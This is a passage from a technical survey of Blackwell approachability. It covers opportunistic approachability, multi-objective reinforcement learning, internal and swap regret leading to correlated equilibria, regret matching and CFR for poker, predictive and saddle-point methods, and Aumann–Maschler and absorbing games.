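The player can also benefit from an opponent who uses only some of the available actions. Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2014), in *Opportunistic Approachability and Generalized No-Regret Problems*, introduced this goal. The player starts with a rule that gives a reply p*(q) to each action q in the opponent's convex action set. For a convex subset Q of that set, let

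S(Q) = the convex hull of the payoffs f(p*(q), q) for all q in Q.

A strategy is opportunistic if the average payoff approaches S(Q) whenever the opponent stays in Q, even though the player does not know Q in advance.

In the two-by-two game, suppose the player sees the opponent's probability q after each round and replies with 1 − q. Against an unrestricted opponent, the target is the segment from (0, 0) to (1/4, 1/4). If q never exceeds 0.1, the target shrinks to the segment from (0, 0) to (0.09, 0.09). The segment from (0, 0) to (1/6, 1/6) is not approachable, because the opponent can exclude it by tossing a fair coin. But an opportunistic player's average payoff approaches it if q never exceeds 0.21.

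The ordinary strategies do not achieve this because they choose an action that is safe against every action of the opponent, including those outside Q, and the player cannot look for the supporting half-spaces of S(Q) without knowing Q. Bernstein and colleagues instead have the player reply to calibrated forecasts of the opponent's actions. With standard forecasting methods, the convergence rate is about T^(−1/d), up to a constant in the exponent, where d is the dimension of the opponent's action set.

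*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* replaces the forecasts with two online learners. The game consists of N epochs of equal length. At the start of each epoch, an outer learner picks a direction u, and an inner learner then picks the player's actions to keep the payoffs small in that direction. At the end of the epoch, the player computes the average q̄ of the opponent's actions in it and the point f(p*(q̄), q̄). Since Q is convex, it contains q̄, so this point is in S(Q). The outer learner uses the difference between the epoch's average payoff and this point to adjust the direction.

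The distance from the average payoff to S(Q) is at most the sum of the inner and outer learners' average regrets. With N epochs of T/N rounds each, these regrets are of order √(N/T) and 1/√N, respectively. Choosing N = √T balances them and gives a rate of T^(−1/4). The player needs only modest computation per round.

A slower algorithm improves the rate by changing the inner learner's losses. The loss of each action p becomes the worst payoff in the direction u against any opponent action seen so far in the epoch. This loss never decreases during an epoch, so its total change is bounded, and suitable learners have only logarithmic regret on such losses. The first term falls to about N/T, and setting N = T^(2/3) gives a rate of T^(−1/3).

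| Case | Rate | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General, efficient algorithm | T^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| General, possibly exponential time | T^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Opponent's action set has dimension at most two | T^(−1/2) | 0.001 |

The table ignores constants and logarithms. In the two general cases, the bounds also grow with the square root and the cube root, respectively, of the dimension of the player's action set. Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable. Suppose the opponent uses a new coordinate with a random sign in each of d rounds, and the player earns the inner product of the two actions. A reply with the right signs would earn 1, so S(Q) is the single number 1. But the player cannot predict the signs, so the expected average payoff after d rounds is 0.

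When the opponent's action set has dimension at most two, the player can assume that future actions will stay in the convex hull of those seen so far. An action outside the hull causes an error proportional to its distance from the hull, but it also enlarges the hull. In the plane, these distances add up to at most order √T whatever the opponent plays, so the usual 1/√T rate still holds. In d dimensions, the same argument bounds the total only by order T^(1−1/d), which gives a worse rate than T^(−1/3) when d is above three.

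These guarantees require every opponent action to be in Q. A relaxed version allows a fraction ε of them to fall outside Q. This adds an error of order (εm)^(1/3), where m is the dimension of the player's action set, so one exception in a thousand rounds can add about 0.1 times m^(1/3). The general algorithms for this version may take exponential time, but an efficient one exists when f(p*(q), q) changes smoothly with q.

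Counting the opponent's actions outside Q works better than measuring their distance from Q, because a small change in the opponent's action can change the reply abruptly. Suppose the payoff is pq, and the reply p is −1 when q is below 1 and 1 otherwise. An opponent who always plays 1 is close to both 0.999 and 1.001. The target is −0.999 if Q contains only 0.999 and 1.001 if Q contains only 1.001, and no average payoff is close to both targets.

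### When actions change a state

In many control problems, an action affects later rounds as well as the current payoff. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the player's action determine the probabilities of the next state. If an opponent's actions also matter, the model is a stochastic game. The single-round half-space condition is the wrong test for these problems, since a player may accept a poor payoff now to reach a better state.

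*A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) illustrates the goal with temperature control. Suppose a cooler brings a room to between 14 and 17 degrees and a heater brings it to between 23 and 26, depending on the weather. The player can keep the long-run average between 19 and 21, even though the temperature itself is never in that range, by cooling when the average so far is above 21 and heating when it is below 19. If humidity matters too, the target is a region in the plane, and the player has to steer the average in many directions instead of two.

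Their method assumes that the game keeps returning to a reference state whatever the players do, with a fixed upper bound on the expected square of the return time. The visits to this state divide the game into cycles, which take the place of rounds. At each visit, the player finds the direction from the average payoff to the nearest point of S, then follows one policy until the next visit. A policy is a rule that chooses actions based on the state and possibly the past. The policy must put the cycle's expected total payoff, divided by the cycle's expected length, on the S side of the hyperplane. Shimkin and Adam Shwartz proved in 1993 that this strategy approaches S, and that a convex set is approachable exactly when suitable policies exist for all directions.

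Mannor and Shimkin consider a player who knows neither the payoffs nor the transition probabilities and must learn during play. They show that finitely many directions are enough to get within any ε of S. If payoffs are vectors in the plane with length at most 1 and ε is 0.1, a player who knows the game needs only 63 directions, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension of the payoffs. The learning player runs a separate reinforcement learning algorithm for each direction, whose reward is the inner product of the payoff and that direction. At each visit to the reference state, the player switches to the algorithm whose direction is closest to the one needed and pauses the others. Once every algorithm still in use is nearly optimal, the average payoff approaches the set of points within ε of S.

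The single-number learning is the weak point, because the algorithms that Mannor and Shimkin suggest for stochastic games are guaranteed to be near-optimal in the long run only if both players use all their actions infinitely often, and an opponent may refuse to. Suitable algorithms are available when there is no opponent. A second version of the method works on one direction at a time and keeps it fixed long enough to learn and steer. Mannor and Shimkin also treat nested families of targets, where the player tries to approach the smallest approachable set without knowing in advance which one it is. This covers problems in which the player maximises one average reward subject to limits on others.

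Misra, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025), in *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process*, replace the many parallel algorithms with a single policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps to raise the reward. An inner loop makes these adjustments between visits to the reference state, using the payoff's inner product with the current direction as the reward. An outer loop recomputes the direction at each visit. Because the policy is a function of features of the state, the method can also handle continuous states such as temperature.

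It assumes that every pair of policies leads to a unique long-run distribution of states and that the expected time between visits to the reference state is finite. The second assumption is hard to meet when states are continuous, because the chance of returning to exactly the same state, such as a temperature, is usually zero.

Misra and colleagues only sketch the proof that the average payoff converges to S. They assume that after each cycle, the updated policy secures at least the value of the single-number game for the current direction. But gradient steps normally improve a policy gradually and can get stuck at one that no small change improves, so one cycle of updates may not reach that value. They also give no rate of convergence. In a simulation of temperature and humidity in a house, with three control policies and an opponent choosing the worst outcome each time, the average payoff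 entered the target region.

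## How does approachability help in finding equilibria and solving games?

The results so far give one player a guarantee that holds whatever the opponents do. When every player uses a strategy with such a guarantee, the guarantees together restrict the record of joint play. If the guarantees are for the right kind of regret, that record must approach an equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose their mixed actions independently, and none of them can gain by changing theirs alone. Robert Aumann dropped the independence requirement in 1974. In his correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their own action. No player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey.

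Let z(j, b) be the probability that the referee tells a given player to play j and tells the others to play the combination b. If g(j, b) is the player's payoff, the condition is that for every pair of actions j and k,

the sum over b of z(j, b) × (g(k, b) − g(j, b)) ≤ 0.

Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, for example, with these payoffs (the first driver's is given first).

| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
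|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The referee picks one of the three combinations that avoid a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding gives 4 on average and going gives 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and their payoffs add up to 10 on average. In this game's three Nash equilibria the payoffs add up to 9, 9 and about 9.33, so even switching between them at random cannot give a total of 10.

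Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. The correlated equilibria form a convex polytope because finitely many linear inequalities define them, whereas the set of Nash equilibria can have a complicated shape. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell give this difference as a reason not to expect simple learning rules to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. They show that such rules do reach the set of correlated equilibria.

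### Internal and swap regret

Ordinary regret compares a player's results with those of one fixed action. Internal regret, which also appeared in the proof of calibration, measures the gain from replacing one action with another. Let D(j, k) be the amount by which the player's average payoff would have risen if they had used k every time they used j and changed nothing else. The player has no internal regret if none of these numbers is positive. Swap regret measures the gain from replacing every action at once, each with its own best alternative, so it is the sum over j of the largest D(j, k), counting 0 for any action that no replacement would improve.

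The regret for not always having played k is the sum of D(j, k) over all j, so a player with low internal regret also has low ordinary regret. The converse is false. Suppose a player uses action 1 in half the rounds, when only action 2 yields a payoff of 1, and action 3 in the other half, when only action 3 yields a payoff of 1. The average payoff is 1/2, and no fixed action does better. But replacing action 1 with action 2 would have raised the average to 1.

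Internal regret matters because of a short calculation by Hart and Mas-Colell. Let z(j, b) now be the fraction of past rounds in which the player used j and the others used b. Grouping the rounds by combination gives

D(j, k) = the sum over b of z(j, b) × (g(k, b) − g(j, b)),

which is the left side of the equilibrium condition. The record of play is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive internal regret. If the positive internal regrets of all the players tend to zero, every limit point of the record satisfies the equilibrium inequalities, so the record's distance from the set of correlated equilibria tends to zero. The record may still wander near that set without settling at a single point.

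No referee is needed, because the shared history of play does the coordinating.

### A strategy with no internal regret

A player with K actions can treat the K(K − 1) internal regrets as the coordinates of a vector payoff and approach the set of vectors with no positive entries. If the player plays action j, coordinate (j, k) of that round's vector payoff is g(k, b) − g(j, b) for each k, and all other coordinates are 0.

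Let R(j, k) be the positive part of D(j, k). These numbers give the direction for the nearest-point strategy. If the player uses the mixed action p, the expected payoff's inner product with this direction is the sum of R(j, k) × pⱼ × (g(k, b) − g(j, b)) over all pairs. In this sum, the total coefficient of g(j, b) is

(p₁R(1, j) + … + p_K R(K, j)) − pⱼ(R(j, 1) + … + R(j, K)).

The player picks p so that this is zero for every j. Such a p always exists. If people move from action j to action k at rate R(j, k), then p is a distribution of people over the actions for which as many arrive at each action as leave it, and every such system of flows has one. The inner product is then zero whatever the other players do, which proves the half-space condition.

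Suppose that R(1, 2) = 0.2, R(2, 3) = 0.1, R(3, 1) = 0.4 and the other regrets are zero. Probability then flows from action 1 to action 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The flows balance when 0.2p₁ = 0.1p₂ = 0.4p₃, so the player uses the three actions with probabilities 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. With only two actions, R(1, 2) is the ordinary regret for action 2, and regret matching gives the balanced distribution.

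If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each round's regret vector has at most K − 1 non-zero entries, so its length is at most √(K − 1). By the bound for cones, each positive average regret is then at most √((K − 1)/T), which is 0.03 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

Finding the balanced distribution requires solving a system of linear equations in every round, which Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure avoids. A player who last used j switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ, where μ is a fixed number large enough to leave some chance of staying with j. The player's switching then approaches balance gradually, over many rounds. The proof groups rounds into blocks that are long enough for this to happen but short enough, compared with the whole game, that the regrets hardly change within a block.

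This simpler rule has a weaker guarantee. The record tends to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one if everyone follows the rule, but an adversary who knows the rule can keep the player's regrets positive. The rule also needs to give players some chance of repeating their last action. Suppose two players score only when their actions match, they start with different actions, and both switch whenever the other action has a positive regret. They will always switch at the same time and never match.

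### Swap regret for large action sets

Someone choosing a route through a network or a complete plan for a card game has too many actions to list, but can often describe the choice as a point p in a d-dimensional convex set P. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting when the player's loss in each round is ℓ·p, a number between −1 and 1. Linear swap regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss from replacing every choice p with Mp + a, for the best matrix M and vector a that map P into itself. Minimizing regret against all maps, including non-linear ones, would be intractable.

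As with the rotations in the section on regret, the player stores averages of products instead of one regret per map. The vector payoff consists of the d² products of an entry of ℓ with an entry of p, together with the d entries of ℓ. The target S is the convex hull of the payoffs from answering each ℓ with the point of P that minimises ℓ·p. At any point of S, no map lowers the player's loss, because the player's choices were already the best in P. So if the average payoff is close to S, every linear swap regret is small.

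Replying to a known ℓ only requires minimising a linear function over P, so the problem suits Bernstein and Shimkin's response-based strategy. With this strategy, the regret is at most

4√T × (greatest length of a payoff vector) × (greatest size of a map).

Both factors depend on the shape of P. Anagnostides and colleagues first stretch and squeeze the space so that, roughly speaking, the largest ellipsoid inside the symmetrised set becomes a ball of radius 1. This leaves the regret unchanged and reduces each factor to order √d, so the regret is of order d√T for every convex set with an interior. The best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm was of order d⁴√T. Ignoring constants, bringing the average regret down to 0.1 in ten dimensions takes 10,000 rounds instead of 10 billion.

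The dependence on d cannot be improved for long games. For one symmetric set and any T above the order of d⁴, Anagnostides and colleagues construct an opponent who forces an expected regret of order d√T. In one part of the set, the opponent makes the player either spread their choices over many corners or suffer regret directly. Varied choices let a hindsight map improve more on the player's results in the other part. For ordinary mixed actions, by contrast, the player can achieve regret of order √(dT log d). The stretching is needed only once. It takes polynomial time for a polytope with listed corners or inequalities, but can be slow if the player has no explicit description of P.

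The response-based strategy and Blackwell's both keep the next payoff behind a hyperplane, but they place it differently. For a direction U, Blackwell's hyperplane touches S, so it consists of the points z with U·z = h(U). The response-based strategy uses the hyperplane U·z = v, where v is the value of the single-number game. The game's solution produces a point s of S with

v ≤ U·s ≤ h(U),

so the second hyperplane is never on the outer side of the first. The payoff lands at least as far in as under Blackwell's rule for the same U. In exchange, the player measures progress against s, which need not be the point of S farthest in the direction U.

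The same strategy also limits "profile swap regret", and this limit protects the player from manipulation by an opponent who knows the algorithm and plans ahead. If all players use it, their joint play approaches a linear correlated equilibrium, the version of correlated equilibrium in which players consider only linear replacements.

### Why averages solve zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, ordinary regret is enough to find a Nash equilibrium. Let f(p, q) be the payoff, which the first player wants large and the second wants small, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the mixed actions they use over T rounds. Since f is linear in each argument, the first player's best fixed action would have earned T × max over p of f(p, q̄), and the second player could have held the total to T × min over q of f(p̄, q). The regrets are therefore

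- R₁ = T × max over p of f(p, q̄) − the total payoff,
- R₂ = the total payoff − T × min over q of f(p̄, q).

When we add them, the total payoff cancels:

max over p of f(p, q̄) − min over q of f(p̄, q) = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

The left side is the equilibrium gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from (p̄, q̄). It is zero exactly when (p̄, q̄) is an equilibrium. If both players use regret matching with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's regret is at most √(2T), so after 10,000 rounds the gap is at most about 0.028.

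The result applies only to the averages, so the players' current mixed actions may keep cycling. It also requires the players' payoffs to sum to zero, which is why players with partly shared interests get only the correlated equilibria described above.

### Regret matching in poker

In a sequential game such as poker, a strategy specifies what a player does at every decision point, meaning every combination of private cards and public moves the player can face. There are far too many complete strategies to list, so counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at each decision point.

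Each copy's payoff for an action is what the player would expect to win by taking it and then following the current strategy, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to this decision point. This probability leaves out the player's own earlier choices, because the player can change those too. With these payoffs, the player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the decision points, so keeping every local regret low keeps the regret for the whole game low.

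A small game illustrates the calculation. Each side puts one chip in the pot, and the player gets a strong or a weak card with equal probability. The player then checks or bets one more chip. After a check, a strong card wins the pot and a weak one loses it. After a bet, the opponent, who has not seen the card, folds or calls. Suppose the opponent currently calls 40 per cent of bets, and the player bets with half of their weak cards.

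- Checking with a weak card loses 1.
- Betting wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, which gives −0.2 on average.
- The current mixture gives −0.6, so the regrets are 0.4 for betting and −0.4 for checking. The weak card comes up half the time, which halves both.

The player therefore bluffs more, and the opponent then starts to regret folding. Over many rounds, their average strategies approach the equilibrium, in which the player bluffs with a third of weak cards and the opponent calls two-thirds of bets. The average at each decision point weights each round by the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead there.

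Oskari Tammelin's variant, regret matching plus, differs only by replacing any negative stored regret with zero after each round. In the earlier three-action example, the stored regrets were 3, −0.5 and 1, and the next round added −0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Regret matching now has 0.3 for the second action, while the plus variant has 0.8, because it had already replaced the −0.5 with zero. If an action has built up a regret of −100, regret matching may need hundreds of good rounds before it tries that action again, while the plus variant tries it after one good round.

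Erasing negative entries preserves the worst-case guarantee. It never lengthens the stored vector, so the vector's length still grows like √T, and each stored entry is at least as large as the true regret. In practice the variant is much faster, especially when the players update in turn and the average gives later rounds more weight. This combination, called CFR+, was used in 2015 to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em.

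### Predictive approachability

*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) traces the difference between the two rules to the learner that picks the direction. The conversion by Abernethy and colleagues has a no-regret learner choose directions of length at most 1. Farina and colleagues let the learner choose from the whole polar cone, which for regret vectors is the set of vectors with no negative entries.

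- If the learner follows the leader with a penalty of |θ|²/(2η), it picks θ = ηR⁺, where R is the sum of the regret vectors. Scaling θ to add up to 1 gives regret matching.
- If it uses gradient descent with step size η, it adds η times the new regret vector to θ and sets negative entries to zero. The same scaling gives regret matching plus.

The scaling removes η, which explains why neither rule has a step size to tune although both learners do.

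Both learners have predictive versions, which use a guess about the next loss when choosing. Farina and colleagues apply this idea to approachability. The player adds a predicted regret vector to the stored one, sets negative entries to zero, and plays in proportion to the result. Once the true payoffs are known, the player discards the prediction and updates the stored vector as usual. The simplest prediction is that the next round will repeat the last one. In the three-action example, the three rules then give these probabilities.

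| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Regret matching plus | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Predictive regret matching plus | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

If eₜ is the length of the difference between the true and predicted regret vectors in round t, the regret is at most √2 × √(e₁² + … + e_T²). Bad predictions worsen the bound by only a constant factor, and perfect ones would reduce it to zero. Because the play is the same for every η, the proof can use whichever η gives the best bound.

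Farina and colleagues used the predictive rule at every decision point and tested it on 18 benchmark games against CFR+ and two variants that discount early rounds, linear CFR and discounted CFR. Each method needs almost the same amount of computation per iteration. The table compares the equilibrium gaps in some of the games.

| Game | Result of the predictive method |
|---|---|
| Battleship, pursuit-evasion | Ahead by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude after 500 iterations, and by about 10 after 2,000 |
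| Goofspiel (a bidding card game) | Ahead by half to one order of magnitude |
| Liar's dice | About level with discounted CFR |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | Fastest |
| Leduc poker (small two-round game) | Slightly ahead of CFR+, behind discounted CFR |
| Last betting round of a real no-limit hand | About level with CFR+, behind discounted CFR |

The accuracy of the predictions largely explains the pattern. The prediction error soon became tiny in Battleship and pursuit-evasion but stayed around 0.001 in the no-limit hand. Poker had been the main test for such algorithms, but the ranking of methods there did not carry over to other games. Discounted CFR, the fastest method on the larger poker games, was often slower than CFR+ elsewhere.

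Farina and colleagues left open whether the predictive rule always achieves a gap of order 1/T in matrix games, as predictive versions of the standard learners do when applied directly to the players' strategies. More recently, Anagnostides and colleagues pointed out that any progress on solving zero-sum games also speeds up their strategy for linear swap regret, which has to solve such a game in every round.

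### Saddle-point problems

Regret matching requires a finite list of actions, but many optimisation problems have the form of a zero-sum game without one. One player picks x from a convex set to make F(x, y) small, and the other picks y from another convex set to make it large, where F is convex in x and concave in y. If both players have no regret, their average choices still solve the problem, but the gap is now at most (R₁ + R₂)/T rather than equal to it.

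Grand-Clément and Kroer (2022) extend the plus variant to such sets in *Solving optimization problems with Blackwell approachability*. They start from the conversion of an approachability strategy into a learner, in which the vector payoff has one more coordinate than the decision. Let κ be the greatest length of a decision x, and let C be the cone generated by the points (κ, x). The learner stores a vector u in C. After each round with gradient c, it does the following.

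1. Add (c·x/κ, −c) to u.
2. Replace the result by its nearest point in C.
3. Scale u so that its first coordinate is κ. The remaining coordinates are the next decision.

The original conversion stores the whole sum and projects it only to find the next decision. Storing the projection instead discards the rest of the sum, just as regret matching plus discards negative regrets. If gradients have length at most L, the average regret is at most √2·κL/√T, and the learner does not need to know L or T. The method is practical only if projecting onto C is quick. For n-dimensional decisions, the projection takes on the order of n steps if the decision set is a ball and n log n if it is the set of mixed actions.

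In the full algorithm, SP-CBA+, the players update in turn, and round t has weight t in the average. This weighting doubles the theoretical bound but worked best in practice. Earlier work on regret matching plus had shown only that updating in turn does no harm. Grand-Clément and Kroer prove that it strictly lowers their bound on the gap whenever a decision changes the stored vector, provided that F is linear in x.

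They ran four groups of experiments.

| Problem | Result of SP-CBA+ |
|---|---|
| Random matrix games, 100 by 50 actions | Level with regret matching plus per iteration, though slower per second at first; both far ahead of two adaptive learners |
| Poker and other sequential games | Level with CFR+ or better per iteration, slower per second |
| Logistic regression with worst-case weights on the data (two artificial and two real data sets) | Far ahead of four standard methods with their theoretical step sizes, and mostly ahead after tuning |
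| Random Markov decision processes, 100 states and 50 actions | Ahead of the same four methods, tuned or not |

The theoretical step sizes are very small because they rely on worst-case bounds, so the standard methods barely moved. The comparison after tuning is more informative, but the step sizes were tuned by choosing among five values based on only ten iterations. Some of the chosen step sizes later made the method diverge, so part of the advantage may reflect the tuning rule. Two of the four standard methods performed worse despite having a better theoretical rate, 1/T. The experiments did not include the specialised method policy iteration, which is already efficient for Markov decision processes of this size.

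### When one player knows more

Approachability also solves games in which the players have different information. In the model of Aumann and Michael Maschler, chance picks one of several states before play begins, and each state has its own payoff table. One player knows the state, while the other knows only the probabilities and sees the actions but not the payoffs. They play repeatedly with the same table, and in each round the informed player gains what the uninformed player loses.

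The uninformed player cannot compute the amount paid so far, but can compute what it would be in each state. Hart and Mas-Colell mention such payoffs as one of the natural uses of vector payoffs. The payoff vector has one coordinate per state, and the uninformed player wants its average to approach an orthant, the set of vectors x with xₖ ≤ cₖ for every state k. This would limit the average payment to cₖ if the true state is k.

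To find the possible limits, let λ be a list of probabilities for the states, and let v(λ) be the value of the game in which neither player knows the state and both use these probabilities. Only directions with no negative entries matter for an orthant, and we can scale each of them to a list λ. In that direction, the smallest inner product the uninformed player can guarantee is v(λ). By Blackwell's theorem, the orthant is therefore approachable exactly when

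λ·c ≥ v(λ) for every λ.

On a graph of v, each choice of c gives a straight line, or a plane if there are more than two states, that never falls below the graph. If the true probabilities of the states are π, the expected average payment is at most π·c, so the uninformed player picks the line that is lowest at π. Its height at π equals the concave envelope of v at that point, where the concave envelope is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v.

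The informed player can secure the same amount, so the strategy is optimal. To do so, the informed player chooses early actions according to a plan that depends on the state, which moves an observer's beliefs from π to one of several lists whose weighted average is π. After that, they ignore the state and play optimally for the new list.

The earlier two-by-two game with f(p, q) = (pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)) is an example. The uninformed player pays 1 in state 1 if both players play 1, and in state 2 if both play 0. If λ is the probability of state 1, v(λ) = λ(1 − λ), which is already concave. For equally likely states, the lowest line is horizontal, with c = (1/4, 1/4), so the uninformed player pays at most 1/4 per round in the long run in either state. If state 1 has probability 0.8, the limits are 0.04 in state 1 and 0.64 in state 2, for an expected payment of 0.16.

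The informed player gains nothing from knowing the state here, because using the knowledge would reveal it. If the two payments of 1 become −1, so that the informed player pays instead, v(λ) is −λ(1 − λ) and its concave envelope is 0. The informed player can then safely reveal the state by always choosing the action that requires no payment in that state.

Perchet and Quincampoix mention Aumann and Maschler's games and Elon Kohlberg's later work as early attempts to handle payoffs that a player cannot see. Perchet applies his own condition for hidden actions to these games to get a strategy for the uninformed player that is optimal up to any chosen ε.

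### Absorbing games

In an absorbing game, some actions can fix the payoff for all later rounds. The classic example is the Big Match, which Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved in 1968. In each round, the player guesses whether the opponent will choose 0 or 1 and scores 1 for a correct guess. But the first time the player guesses 1, that round's score repeats forever.

A player who never guesses 1 scores nothing against an opponent who always chooses 1. A player who guesses 1 with a fixed positive probability each day will eventually guess it, and scores almost nothing in the long run if the opponent always chooses 0. The player can still guarantee an average score as close to 1/2 as desired by guessing 1 rarely, with a probability that depends on the opponent's past choices.

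The earlier methods for games with states rely on returning to a reference state, which is impossible after absorption. *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* handles this by letting both the payoff function and the inner product that defines distances and angles change from round to round.

Approachability gives a new proof that absorbing games with compact action sets have a limit value and a uniform value. A uniform value is a number v such that, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that guarantees v to within ε in every sufficiently long game, without knowing when the game will end.
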